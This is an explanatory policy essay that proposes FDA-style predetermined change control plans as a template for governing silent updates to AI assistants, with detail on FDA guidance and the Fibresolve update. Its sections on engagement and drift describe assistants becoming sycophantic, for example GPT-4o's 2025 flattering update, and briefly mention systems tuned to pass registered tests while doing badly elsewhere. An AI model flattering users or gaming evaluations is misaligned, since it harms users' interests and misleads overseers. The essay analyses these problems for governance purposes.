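# FDA predetermined change control plans as a template for governing AI updates

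## Why updates to AI assistants raise a change-control problem

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. People use assistants to draft letters, understand lab results and talk over private decisions. The company that develops an assistant keeps changing it while it is in service, so an assistant that someone came to trust in June may behave differently in October, even though its name and chat window are the same.

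In engineering, "change control" means rules set in advance for who may alter a product, in what ways and after which checks. Makers of aircraft and medical devices work under such rules. Since 2022, US law has allowed an unusual form of change control for medical devices, in which the FDA authorizes a device together with a written plan for later changes to it. A counterpart for general AI assistants, an assistant change plan, is so far hypothetical. The case for one starts with the fact that many parts of an assistant can change and users can see little of this.

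### The parts of an assistant

An AI assistant is built on a language model, whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model on text and on people's ratings of its answers. More training changes the weights, and the developer would struggle to preserve the old behavior exactly. The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* cites an OpenAI developer who posts as "Roon" and says that a model's "personality" can shift with every training run, even on the same data, because training involves chance. This is a social media remark, not a measurement, but it fits what users noticed early on. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4's behavior changed in the months after its 2023 release, and that OpenAI conceded that performance on some tasks might have worsened while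 most of its metrics improved.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users do not normally see. The developer can rewrite it without training the model. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI's first fix was a new system prompt, which it rolled out overnight. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference over the course of the conversation, an instruction few reviewers would question.

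An assistant's memory stores notes on the user and earlier conversations, which the assistant uses to tailor its answers. A developer can change what memory stores or where it applies. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI began letting users bring their memories into temporary chats, which previously had no access to them, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Memory also accumulates automatically as the user talks, so two people who ask the same question on the same day may get different answers.

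Many assistants run several models and use another component, the router, to pick the one that replies. GPT-5 was several models when it came out in August 2025, though many users took it for one, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the router as continuously trained on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often the answers are correct. So part of the product was learning from user approval while in service, and its individual changes had no release dates. OpenAI also changes routing deliberately. In September 2026 it retired automatic switching to its slower reasoning mode for subscribers to two paid plans, but kept automatic switching for safety purposes.

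Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, add to the list, including safety filters, search components, access to tools and the amount of computing the system may use on an answer. They point out that current governance obligations attach mainly to the model, while many changes happen in the layers around it. For this reason, "update" is best taken to mean any change by the developer that alters an assistant's behavior, whichever part it affects.

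Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent when it materially affects what users experience and the developer does not disclose it. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight keep public release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in them. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of those seven discloses which dated version of a model the chatbot is running. Seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results, but none of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system now in service is the one it tested. One rater scored the companies from public documents and a co-author audited the evidence, so the figures cover only what the companies make public, not what they record internally.

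Business customers are somewhat better off, because software developers who reach the models through a programming interface (API) can often request a fixed version by name. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI whom Willison quotes, said in 2025 that the company never silently changes a model in the API, with the explicit exception of "chatgpt-4o-latest". By contrast, Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept one model name for nineteen months while the system behind it went through ten documented releases.

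Even when companies announce updates, they leave out a good deal. In October 2026 OpenAI moved ChatGPT's ordinary chats to new GPT-6 models, replaced the voice model, revised its top "Pro" model and added another model for work and coding. Its announcements describe speed, formats and new abilities, but none compares how readily the old and new versions agree with the user. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an essay on the OECD's AI site that draws on a study of 143 changelogs, describes AI models as constantly changing and finds that most updates are not comprehensively assessed.

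### Engagement, user welfare, sycophancy and drift

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to quit her job. She is angry with her manager and has two months of savings and no other job offer. One version of the assistant asks about her savings and suggests looking for another job before resigning. Another version tells her she deserves better and should trust her instinct. She prefers the second answer, clicks the approval button, and comes back the next evening to work on her resignation letter.

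Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, measured for example by return visits, session length or approval clicks. The agreeing version scores higher on all of these. User welfare is how well the user's life and considered interests fare, as distinct from what she clicks on or approves in the moment. The agreeing version probably does worse on welfare, though quitting might turn out to be right for her. But it would have told her to quit either way. Sycophancy is this readiness to agree with or flatter the user, even when doing so makes the assistant less accurate or harms the user's interests. It is hard to establish from one reply because it shows up over many conversations, when the assistant endorses good and bad plans alike.

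Engagement and welfare often rise together, because people return to things that help them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) relies on this link. The company writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. In the example, the return visit would count in favor of the version that gave the worse advice. OpenAI knows of this difficulty. In the same post, it admits that an update had made its model "too agreeable", promises better measures of long-term usefulness, and says that a user who asks whether to leave a boyfriend should get help thinking it through, not a verdict. These are statements of intent, and the post gives no figures that would let an outsider check them.

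Drift is a gradual change in behavior away from a baseline, the reviewed version against which later versions are compared. For example, a baseline might urge caution in 90 of 100 test conversations with people who want to resign without savings. If each update lowers that number by one, the drop is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between test runs, and each update brings some other improvement, such as speed or a friendlier tone. After fifteen updates the number is 75, though nobody at the company decided that it should be. Behavior can also drift between updates, because a router keeps learning or a memory fills with one person's preferences.

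### The update problem in medicine

Regulators of medical products faced a version of this problem first. Unlike a drug, software that learns from data can change after approval. Specialists distinguish "locked" systems, whose parameters stay fixed once in use, from "adaptive" ones, which continue to learn. In the *Science* essay *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) asked whether a regulator that has found a medical algorithm safe and effective should authorize only the version the maker submitted, or also an algorithm that keeps learning and adapting to new conditions.

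The choice between authorizing adaptive systems and insisting on locked ones is known as "the update problem". *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) describes the drawbacks of each option. A regulator that authorizes adaptive systems may expose patients to risks that arise only after its review. One is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a system overwrites what it learned earlier and its performance suddenly drops. A regulator that insists on locked systems gives up much of the benefit of adaptation, such as a device's ability to tune itself to one patient's physiology or one hospital's population. It may also leave known flaws in use, because manufacturers that must submit a new application for each repair have a reason to delay it.

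The FDA, the US agency that authorizes medical devices, proposed a middle way between the two in a draft framework of April 2019. Makers would describe in their first application how an algorithm would change, within what limits, and how they would control the risks. Congress put a version of the idea into law in 2022. The resulting predetermined change control plan (an FDA plan, for short) lists future changes to a device and the tests each must pass, and the FDA authorizes it together with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new marketing submission, the application it would otherwise file before selling or significantly changing a device.

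The 2019 draft had critics from the start. Babic and colleagues argued that the choice between locked and adaptive systems, and the FDA's approach to it, missed the central risks, some of which arise even when the algorithm stays the same. The people it is used on may come to differ from those whose data trained it (covariate shift), or the relation between symptoms and disease may change (concept drift). Babic and colleagues therefore wanted continuous monitoring of how systems perform in use. Hatherley and Sparrow objected that the draft gave little indication of how monitoring would work and even suggested that manufacturers might do it themselves. Each criticism either predates the statute or does not address it, but both apply easily to assistants. If an assistant tested mainly on programmers' questions becomes popular with lonely teenagers, it presents new risks even though its weights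 and instructions have not changed.

An assistant does not fit well into either medical category, locked or adaptive. Its developer typically replaces the model from time to time, which resembles releasing a series of locked products, but a router like GPT-5's is fully adaptive. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that when copies of one system learn from local data at different hospitals and diverge, regulators might have to monitor every copy, at great expense. An assistant with memory can likewise differ from user to user, and no regulator could examine every variant, so any review would have to rely on samples.

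Developers of AI assistants also have different incentives from makers of medical software, and this difference matters more than the technical ones. Medical writers on updates worry mainly that a learning system will go wrong by accident. A company earns nothing extra when patients become attached to its scan-reading software. An assistant's developer may well profit from an update that leaves users worse off, if they use the product more. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will keep subscribing. That holds to the extent that users can tell whether they have been helped. The woman who resigned with the assistant's encouragement may not know for months whether it helped her, and may never connect the result with the advice.

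### What a change plan would have to prevent

The question is whether limits on behavioral change, registered in advance and backed by compulsory re-review, could stop a developer from gradually trading user welfare for engagement. Registering the limits with an outside body keeps the developer from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the test results. If a change falls outside the plan or crosses a limit, the developer must undergo a new outside examination. Gradual change is hard to catch because a check of only the latest update would pass every step from 90 down to 75.

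Such trades come about in three ways, and a plan acts differently on each.

A trade-off is deliberate when the people responsible know an update will leave users worse off but release it to increase engagement. A plan prohibits such a release. To go ahead anyway, they would have to openly break a registered limit, falsify a result, or tune the assistant to do well on the registered tests and badly elsewhere. How much this deters them depends on whether an outsider can check the results and impose a penalty larger than the revenue from the extra engagement.

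A developer can make a harmful trade-off without intending or noticing it. For example, a company might test two candidate versions on samples of its users, compare return visits and approval clicks, and release the version that scores higher, without measuring anything that would reveal the harm. A plan that requires developers to measure such harms could help even if penalties are weak, because a developer that learns of the damage may want to repair it. However, this depends on choosing the right measures. A plan that tests for flattery will not catch an assistant that gradually discourages people from consulting their friends.

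In the remaining case, the developer notices the harm but does not correct it. Testers raise concerns or complaints accumulate, but the version stays in service because withdrawing it is expensive, the evidence is open to dispute, or nobody is responsible for deciding. A plan can take that decision away from the company by making re-review automatic once a measure crosses its limit. The trigger has to be too definite for managers to dispute, without being so sensitive that chance variation sets it off every month.

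An update can change an assistant's behavior in ways the developer intended, noticed but did not intend, or has not noticed. An unnoticed change can become a noticed one within a week, and outsiders will seldom know which case they are seeing, since all three look the same in the assistant's answers. A rule that required proof of intent would mostly fail for lack of evidence, whereas limits on measured behavior apply whatever the developer knew or wanted.

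## How an FDA change control plan works

An FDA plan puts limits of this kind on a medical device. The manufacturer proposes them when it applies to sell the device or to change one already on sale.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA had allowed something similar on a small scale for years. In the FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), a webinar on plans for all types of device, agency staff said that a manufacturer could already extend a product's expiration date without a new application if it used the test methods described in the original one. The discussion paper of April 2019 extended the idea to software that learns from data, and proposed a plan with two elements. "Pre-specifications" listed the types of change the manufacturer might make, and an "algorithm change protocol" set out how it would develop, test and control each one. Some manufacturers still use these names. *Paired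 Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses them to describe the update of a lung-diagnosis device. The FDA now calls the two elements the description of modifications and the modification protocol, and has added an impact assessment.

Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis on December 29, 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers every type of medical device and does not mention AI. FDA staff described it in a webinar as self-executing, meaning the agency could authorize plans without first writing regulations or guidance.

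The FDA issued guidance anyway, publishing a draft for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and a final version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It reissued the document on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The agency's web page for the new version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lists no changes and describes the same three-part plan. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a legal summary of the 2025 text, describes rules on labeling, deviations and comparison that match the earlier ones. Both versions also include a decision flowchart and six example scenarios. The substance therefore appears unchanged, though individual passages may differ.

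### What binds manufacturers and what does not

A device can reach the US market by three main routes. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective. Clearance, also called 510(k) after a section of the Act, requires the manufacturer to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

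Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4), a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get an unfinished device onto the market by promising to fix it later. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. Section 515C does not cover the De Novo route, for which the FDA relies on another part of the Act.

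Congress also listed three things that the FDA "may require" in a plan, but does not have to: labeling that users need as the device changes, notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changes. Most of an actual plan covers retraining data, acceptance criteria, cumulative effects and monitoring in use. These elements come from the guidance, which binds neither the FDA nor the public. A manufacturer can propose a different approach if that approach satisfies the statute and the regulations.

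Recommendations gain legal force once the FDA authorizes a particular plan. The plan then becomes part of the device's marketing authorization, and the authorization letter cites it by title and version number. A manufacturer that chooses to make changes under the plan must follow it, and can break the law by ignoring an acceptance criterion that it proposed itself.

Plans are optional for manufacturers. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December text, stressed that they may keep filing a new submission for each significant change. The FDA can also turn down a plan without turning down the device. If the manufacturer and FDA reviewers cannot resolve the problems in a plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA may authorize the device alone.

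The FDA's decision on a plan also depends on the manufacturer's quality system, the documented procedures by which it designs, produces and changes its products. Regulations require every device maker to have one. The FDA must refuse a plan in an application for premarket approval if the manufacturing does not conform to those regulations. For a cleared device, it may refuse if the failure to conform could seriously endanger health. A plan lets the company make changes that FDA reviewers would otherwise check, so its record in managing changes matters more than usual.

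### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the characteristics and performance the device should have afterwards. It also gives the expected frequency of updates.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. The FDA recommends that it have four components.

Data management covers how the company will collect new data, whom the data should represent, and how it will establish the right answer for each case. For a scan-reading program, the right answer might be the agreed opinion of several specialists or the result of a biopsy. The company should keep test data separate from training data, so that the developers cannot fit the model to the test, and should generally collect the two from different sites.

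Retraining practices specify which parts of the software may change, by what methods, and what triggers retraining. The trigger could be a fixed date, enough new data, or a sign that the data have drifted.

The performance evaluation part of the plan sets the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. Comparison with the original catches a gradual decline, like the assistant's from 90 to 75. If a device improved from 90 to 96 and then fell back to 90 in one update, only the comparison with the last version would show the loss. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will check that a gain on one measure does not cause an unacceptable loss on another.

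If a change misses its acceptance criteria, the plan should commit the manufacturer to record the failure and abandon the change. But according to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the final guidance clarifies that only an "unresolvable" failure blocks a change. If the manufacturer traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, it may run the test again. That is reasonable when, for example, a corrupted file spoiled the first run. However, the manufacturer does this analysis itself, and a company that badly wants to release a change has a motive to find a harmless explanation.

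Update procedures describe how the change will reach users, what the company will tell them and how it will watch for problems afterwards. The appendix to the guidance lists many questions on these points, including whether users can decline an update, how the company would notice falling performance in one group of patients, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. According to Baumhardt, the final text replaced the draft's "real-world monitoring" with "post-market surveillance plans and procedures", which she takes to suggest a more formal approach. This only partly answers Hatherley and Sparrow's objection to the 2019 proposal. The FDA now expects a plan to cover surveillance, but manufacturers still carry it out, and the guidance says only that it "may include" monitoring of performance in real use.

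The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the plan. The manufacturer compares the unchanged device with the device as it would be after each change alone. It then discusses the risks of harm and bias, how the planned tests address them, how one change would affect another, and what all the changes would do together. The manufacturer writes the assessment before any of the changes exist, so its account of their combined effect is a forecast. It measures the effects later under the protocol, which should include plans for testing the whole device after each change and for testing the planned changes together.

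The FDA suggests linking the parts of the plan in a table, with a row for each planned change and a column for each component of the protocol. A reviewer can see from an empty cell that the company has listed a change without saying, for example, how it would test it.

### Which changes a plan may cover

The FDA wants a plan to contain only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. In the FDA's 2024 webinar, staff said that a plan should not list everything a manufacturer might do, and that too many changes, or changes to too many aspects of a device, could make it hard for the agency to reach a decision. Reviewers have to assess the modified device before the manufacturer has made any of the changes.

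The December 2024 guidance names three types of change that may qualify. The first is an improvement in measured performance, usually from retraining on new data of the same kind. The second is a change to the device's inputs, such as making an image-reading program work with another brand of scanner. The third covers some changes in use, such as adapting a device to a particular subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA has already authorized it.

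Every change must keep the device within its intended use. In general it should also stay within the "indications for use", which specify the condition and the patients the device is for, because the FDA considers most changes to them too hard to assess in advance. The FDA's August 2024 draft guidance on plans for all types of device lists other changes that generally do not belong in a plan, including any that may need new clinical data, a switch from prescription to over-the-counter sale, and fixes for a recall or a safety problem. Manufacturers of locked systems delay repairs because each needs a new application. A plan can only partly solve this, because a company would still have to apply for any significant repair to a known safety problem.

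The FDA says the changes should also be "intended to maintain or improve the safety or effectiveness of the device". A change made only to get people to use the device more would not qualify under that wording, even if it did no measurable harm. The acceptance criteria then test whether the change did what the manufacturer said it was for.

A manufacturer should state in its plan whether software will make each change automatically or people will review and release it. The FDA will consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far such changes can go and discuss them with the agency before applying. The manufacturer should also state whether a change will be uniform across all devices or vary by place or patient, and what local conditions justify any variation. Retraining a ventilator program separately for certain hospitals, for example,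 is a local change. In these terms, GPT-5's router and an assistant's memory both change automatically, but the router changes uniformly and the memory locally.

### Deciding whether a change needs a new submission

The guidance ends with six hypothetical devices, and the first shows how the decision works. It is an intensive care program that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms, but a model that sounds the alarm less often could also miss more real emergencies.

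The plan therefore sets two acceptance criteria. The false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the program detects, must not fall below the original device's by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. The retrained model must detect at least 93%, and the test must include enough cases to show that its true sensitivity is unlikely to be below 93%, so a result of 93.5% from a small sample would not be enough.

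The manufacturer first checks whether the plan lists the change, then whether it made the change using the methods in the protocol and met the criteria. In the FDA's first scenario, both conditions are met, so the manufacturer releases the new model, updates the labeling, informs users and files a record in its quality system. It does not need to make a new submission to the FDA.

In the second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model again and finds that its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are unchanged. It also discovers that the model can now predict instability before it begins, and it wants to advertise this. That requires a new submission, because the claim would change the indications for use and the plan contains no method for testing such predictions. An early warning might well save lives, but the FDA has not reviewed the claim or a way to check it. The retrained model also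 did not meet the criterion for the planned change, because its false-alarm rate had not fallen.

The other five devices follow the same pattern:

| Invented device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion analysis for primary care | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | A version that patients use themselves |
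| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition, at the sites concerned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Shoulder ultrasound | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in a subset of children |
| Feeding tube X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs in the same images |
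| Imaging system sold with a drug | Faster detection, with accuracy kept above a set level | Use on patients outside the intended population |

The ventilator example shows that listing a change in the plan is not enough. The manufacturer had planned the retraining but could not use the reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer) that its protocol specified. So it had to apply again, even though the FDA had accepted the change itself.

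When a change fails either question, the ordinary rules for device changes apply. The manufacturer of a cleared device must file a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or is a major change to the intended use. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, whose manufacturer must file for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. Changes below the threshold need only a record in the quality system and, for approved devices, a mention in periodic reports. They do not belong in a plan, which is only for changes that would otherwise require a submission.

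Before releasing a significant change that its plan doesn't cover, a manufacturer must generally file a new submission and wait for authorization. Monitoring the results after release doesn't replace this step. Monitoring is part of the plan's update procedures and applies to changes that have already passed their tests.

The FDA also expects almost any revision to the plan itself to need its own review, so a manufacturer cannot simply relax an acceptance criterion it finds inconvenient. In its submission, the manufacturer can ask the agency to authorize a revised plan, a modified device or both.

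The manufacturer answers all these questions itself. It produces the evidence it would have sent to the FDA and keeps it on file. The agency encourages companies to ask when they are unsure, but a company that is sure, or claims to be, can go ahead without asking. The arrangement therefore relies on honest records and on the possibility that an inspector will read them.

### Deviations and labeling

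The FDA calls it a "deviation" when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its authorized plan, whatever the reason. Examples are a failure in data management or retraining, or a missed performance criterion. A manufacturer does not deviate if it skips a planned change, files a new submission when it could have used the plan, or makes a change too small to need a submission.

According to the FDA, a deviation from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded". The Act applies these terms to devices that fall short of its authorization requirements, as well as to contaminated or falsely labeled ones. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal. The FDA can respond by, for example, seizing the products or asking a court for an injunction. It must first learn of the deviation, and it can then decide whether to act.

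Users learn about a plan mainly through the labeling, which for software includes the instructions and release notes. The FDA recommends stating there that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After each change, the manufacturer should describe what it changed and how, the data it used, and how well the device now performs. It should not describe planned changes before making them, since users might think the device already has them. If the labeling claims an update that has not happened, the device may count as misbranded for that reason alone.

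The FDA also recommends that the public summary of its decision outline the planned changes, the tests and the required performance. Companies may leave out trade secrets, but a doctor who follows these documents could still learn in advance how a device may change and what standard the changes must meet. Silent updates, in Abraham and Bucknall's sense, would be hard to reconcile with such labeling.

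### The Fibresolve update

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from some 200 related conditions. If scans do not settle the diagnosis, a patient may need a surgical biopsy, which can cause serious complications or death. Fibresolve, a program made by IMVARIA, analyzes chest CT scans to support the diagnosis before any invasive test. The FDA authorized it through the De Novo route in 2024, together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, including IMVARIA staff, published the results of the first update in July 2026.

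Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, IMVARIA added a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. The two models produce the answer jointly. When the extra information is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 test patients, the program uses version 1. The company trained the new model on the same group of patients as the old one, so the improvement must have come from the added inputs and the new design.

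The plan required version 2 to meet the endpoints set for version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. (Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly identifies as not having it.) Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of ten percentage points.

The company ran both versions on the scans from 300 patients that had supported the original authorization. Of these patients, 83 had the disease and 217 had something else. Surgical tissue supported 94.7% of the diagnoses, and none of the patients' data had been used for training.

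Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 cases, for a sensitivity of 44.6%, compared with 34 cases and 41.0% for version 1. It wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217 patients, for a specificity of 88.0%, compared with 29 patients and 86.6% for version 1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, and for specificity from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.7. Both intervals exclude a ten-point loss by a wide margin, so version 2 passed. It also met the fixed endpoints.

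These figures show that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but not that it is better, since both intervals include zero. The researchers claim only modest improvements. Both versions found just 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well, the group in which the disease is hardest to spot. On the thin-slice scans the program is mainly meant for, version 2 detected 23 of 40 cases and version 1 detected 22.

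The margin was generous, though the company did not end up needing it. A ten-point drop in sensitivity would mean missing about eight more of the 83 cases, on top of the 49 that version 1 already missed. The researchers report that the plan fixed the margin in advance and based it on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. That makes the choice transparent, but a confidence interval describes the uncertainty of a measurement and is little help in deciding how much worse a diagnosis patients should have to accept.

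Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients cannot distort it. It also has drawbacks. The scans came from two US centers and from collections gathered between 2005 and 2018, whereas the FDA wants test data to reflect the patients a device serves now. IMVARIA also already knew how version 1 had done on this group. A company learns a little more about a test set each time it uses it, and may end up with a program suited mainly to those patients. Reusing the data once carries little risk, but a fifth or sixth reuse would be harder to defend. In the appendix to its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will guard against this risk.

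### How the FDA treats earlier changes

Under the plan, IMVARIA did not have to show these results to the FDA before releasing version 2. Two rules determine how the FDA treats such changes if it later reviews the device or a competitor's.

One rule, in section 515C of the statute, governs which version of a device can serve as a predicate, the existing device to which a new one is compared. A company seeking clearance for a rival program as equivalent to Fibresolve would have to compare it with version 1, as the FDA authorized it, and not with version 2. The rule matters most when a plan permits some loss of performance. Suppose that a cleared device detects 90% of cases, and its plan allows a drop of three points in exchange for speed. Without this rule, rivals could compare their products with the changed device at 87% and then obtain plans allowing another three-point drop, so the standard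 would fall with each generation of products.

The protection lasts only until the next submission. If the manufacturer later obtains clearance for a version that includes the changes, that version can serve as a predicate. The 87% device could then become the new standard, but only after the FDA had examined it. The rule also applies only to comparisons made in a submission, so it does not require a manufacturer to test its own updates against the original device. That requirement comes from the guidance and binds a company only if its plan includes it.

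The other rule states what the FDA intends to do when a manufacturer with an authorized plan files a new submission. The manufacturer should summarize the changes it has made under the plan, because the agency needs to know how the device currently performs. But the FDA does not intend to re-review whether those changes were adequate, as long as the manufacturer made them according to the plan. A plan would save little work if the FDA reviewed every change again later.

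The drawback is that a mistake in the original plan can persist. If the reviewers accepted too wide a margin or a measure that misses the real harm, each update that meets the criteria still counts as properly made, and the next submission does not reopen the question. The FDA would see the device's current performance in that submission and could object to it, but a company that stays within its plan may have no reason to file one for years. Until then, the company may be the only one comparing the current device with the one the FDA reviewed.

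## What the FDA's experience shows so far

IMVARIA updated Fibresolve under its plan, but most manufacturers of AI devices do not have a plan. Researchers disagree about how many do.

### How many devices have plans

The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress gave them a legal basis, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) reports that 53 devices had plans by the end of 2024. Only 15 of them were among the 1,016 AI devices the FDA had authorized by then. On this count, most devices with plans were not AI devices, although a problem faced by AI companies prompted the idea.

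Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) provide the newest count covering several years in a research letter, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. They searched FDA databases and found 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 had plans. Eglovitch summarizes the letter in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of 2024 alone, reports 28 plans among 168 devices, more than half of them in radiology. The consultancy Innolitics published two other counts, in *2025 Year in Review* and *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

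| Count | Period | AI devices | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho | To the end of 2024 | 1,016 | 15 | 1.5% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| Innolitics | 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10% |
| Innolitics | April to June 2026 | 86 | 12 | 14% |

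Counts of AI devices with predetermined change control plans conflict. Carvalho counted 15 up to the end of 2024, but another count for 2024 alone is 28. Those 28 and the 30 that Innolitics counted for 2025 make 58 in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years.

The estimates probably differ mainly because researchers disagree over what counts as having a plan, not because they looked at different numbers of devices. Some might rely on a label in an FDA database, while others include any summary that mentions a plan. Innolitics says only that its 12 records for 2026 "referenced" one, so a device with an existing plan could be counted twice if its company applied to change it. The device counts themselves look consistent. The FDA authorized 253 AI devices in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, and Innolitics counted 295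 in 2025. That leaves 246 of Dabek and colleagues' 794 for 2023, which is plausible. However, the study of 2024 covered only 168 of that year's 253 devices. If none of the other 85 had a plan, the share would be 11%, not 17%.

By any of these counts, at least five in six AI devices have no plan. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with differing levels of experience had obtained one, and concluded that "unidentified barriers" were holding the others back. Manufacturers may find the ordinary route bearable. The median clearance took 142 days in 2025, according to Innolitics, and a company that changes its device every year or two may prefer that wait to justifying a list of future changes in advance. Developers of AI assistants release updates far more often, so a plan would save them much more work if they had to seek clearance for each one. They currently do not have to, so they lack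 a device maker's main reason for volunteering to submit a plan.

Outsiders can see only part of the existing plans. According to Eglovitch, the public documents for 90% of the 43 devices reported a list of planned changes, 83% a modification protocol and 72% an impact assessment. The FDA may have seen the missing parts, but for about four devices, a doctor reading the public documents would not learn what the manufacturer may change. The guidance steers the lists toward retraining, new inputs such as Fibresolve's patient data, and some changes in use.

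About three-quarters of the plans also described how the company would tell users about a change. Most of these relied on the labeling or instructions, and only a third used a notice in the software, where a busy user is more likely to see it.

*AEGIS*, a paper that proposes a monitoring system for AI medical devices, reports that manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorization and validate each change before releasing it, even when the change falls within a plan. A device with a plan is therefore usually updated through a series of locked versions, unlike GPT-5's router, which keeps learning in use.

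### What manufacturers changed before plans were common

In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how AI devices changed in the years when significant updates normally needed a new application. They started with the FDA's list of AI authorizations up to October 2022 and added later authorizations, up to July 2023, that named a listed device as their predicate. They counted an authorization as an update if the same manufacturer had made the predicate and both products used AI and had the same FDA product code. They matched 567 authorizations to 416 devices.

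Manufacturers had updated 101 of the 416 devices at least once, typically 17 months after the previous authorization. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new task. FractureDetect, for example, first covered wrists, and later ankles and elbows. Another common change, in 21 devices, was accepting new kinds of input. Manufacturers reported retraining only six devices on new data, and for only three did they give any idea of how much data they used. For a further 22, they reported improved algorithms without specifying the improvement, so the true number of retrained devices may be higher.

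Wu and colleagues infer that companies have a stronger commercial reason to add features they can advertise than to improve the model they already sell. The cost of collecting new data may also be part of the reason. Their figures come from FDA documents, so they exclude changes companies made without filing. If the inference is right, commercial incentives influence updates in medicine too, although they favor new claims rather than heavier use.

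More recent filings look similar. Innolitics counted 84 clearances in the second quarter of 2026, 12 of which were through the "Special 510(k)", a shorter application for changes to a company's own device. These covered changes such as new outputs, new patient populations and different ways of installing the software.

Wu and colleagues also tested how retraining affects models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They trained each model on images from one of three US hospitals, tested it at the other two, and then retrained it on 5,000 images from a new hospital. They scored the models by "area under the curve" (AUC), on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained at the National Institutes of Health scored only 0.645 at a Boston hospital. Retraining on Boston images raised this to 0.883, but its score on its original patients fell from 0.835 to 0.691. Across all six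 pairings, retraining raised the AUC at the new hospital by an average of 0.075 and lowered it at the old one by an average of 0.176.

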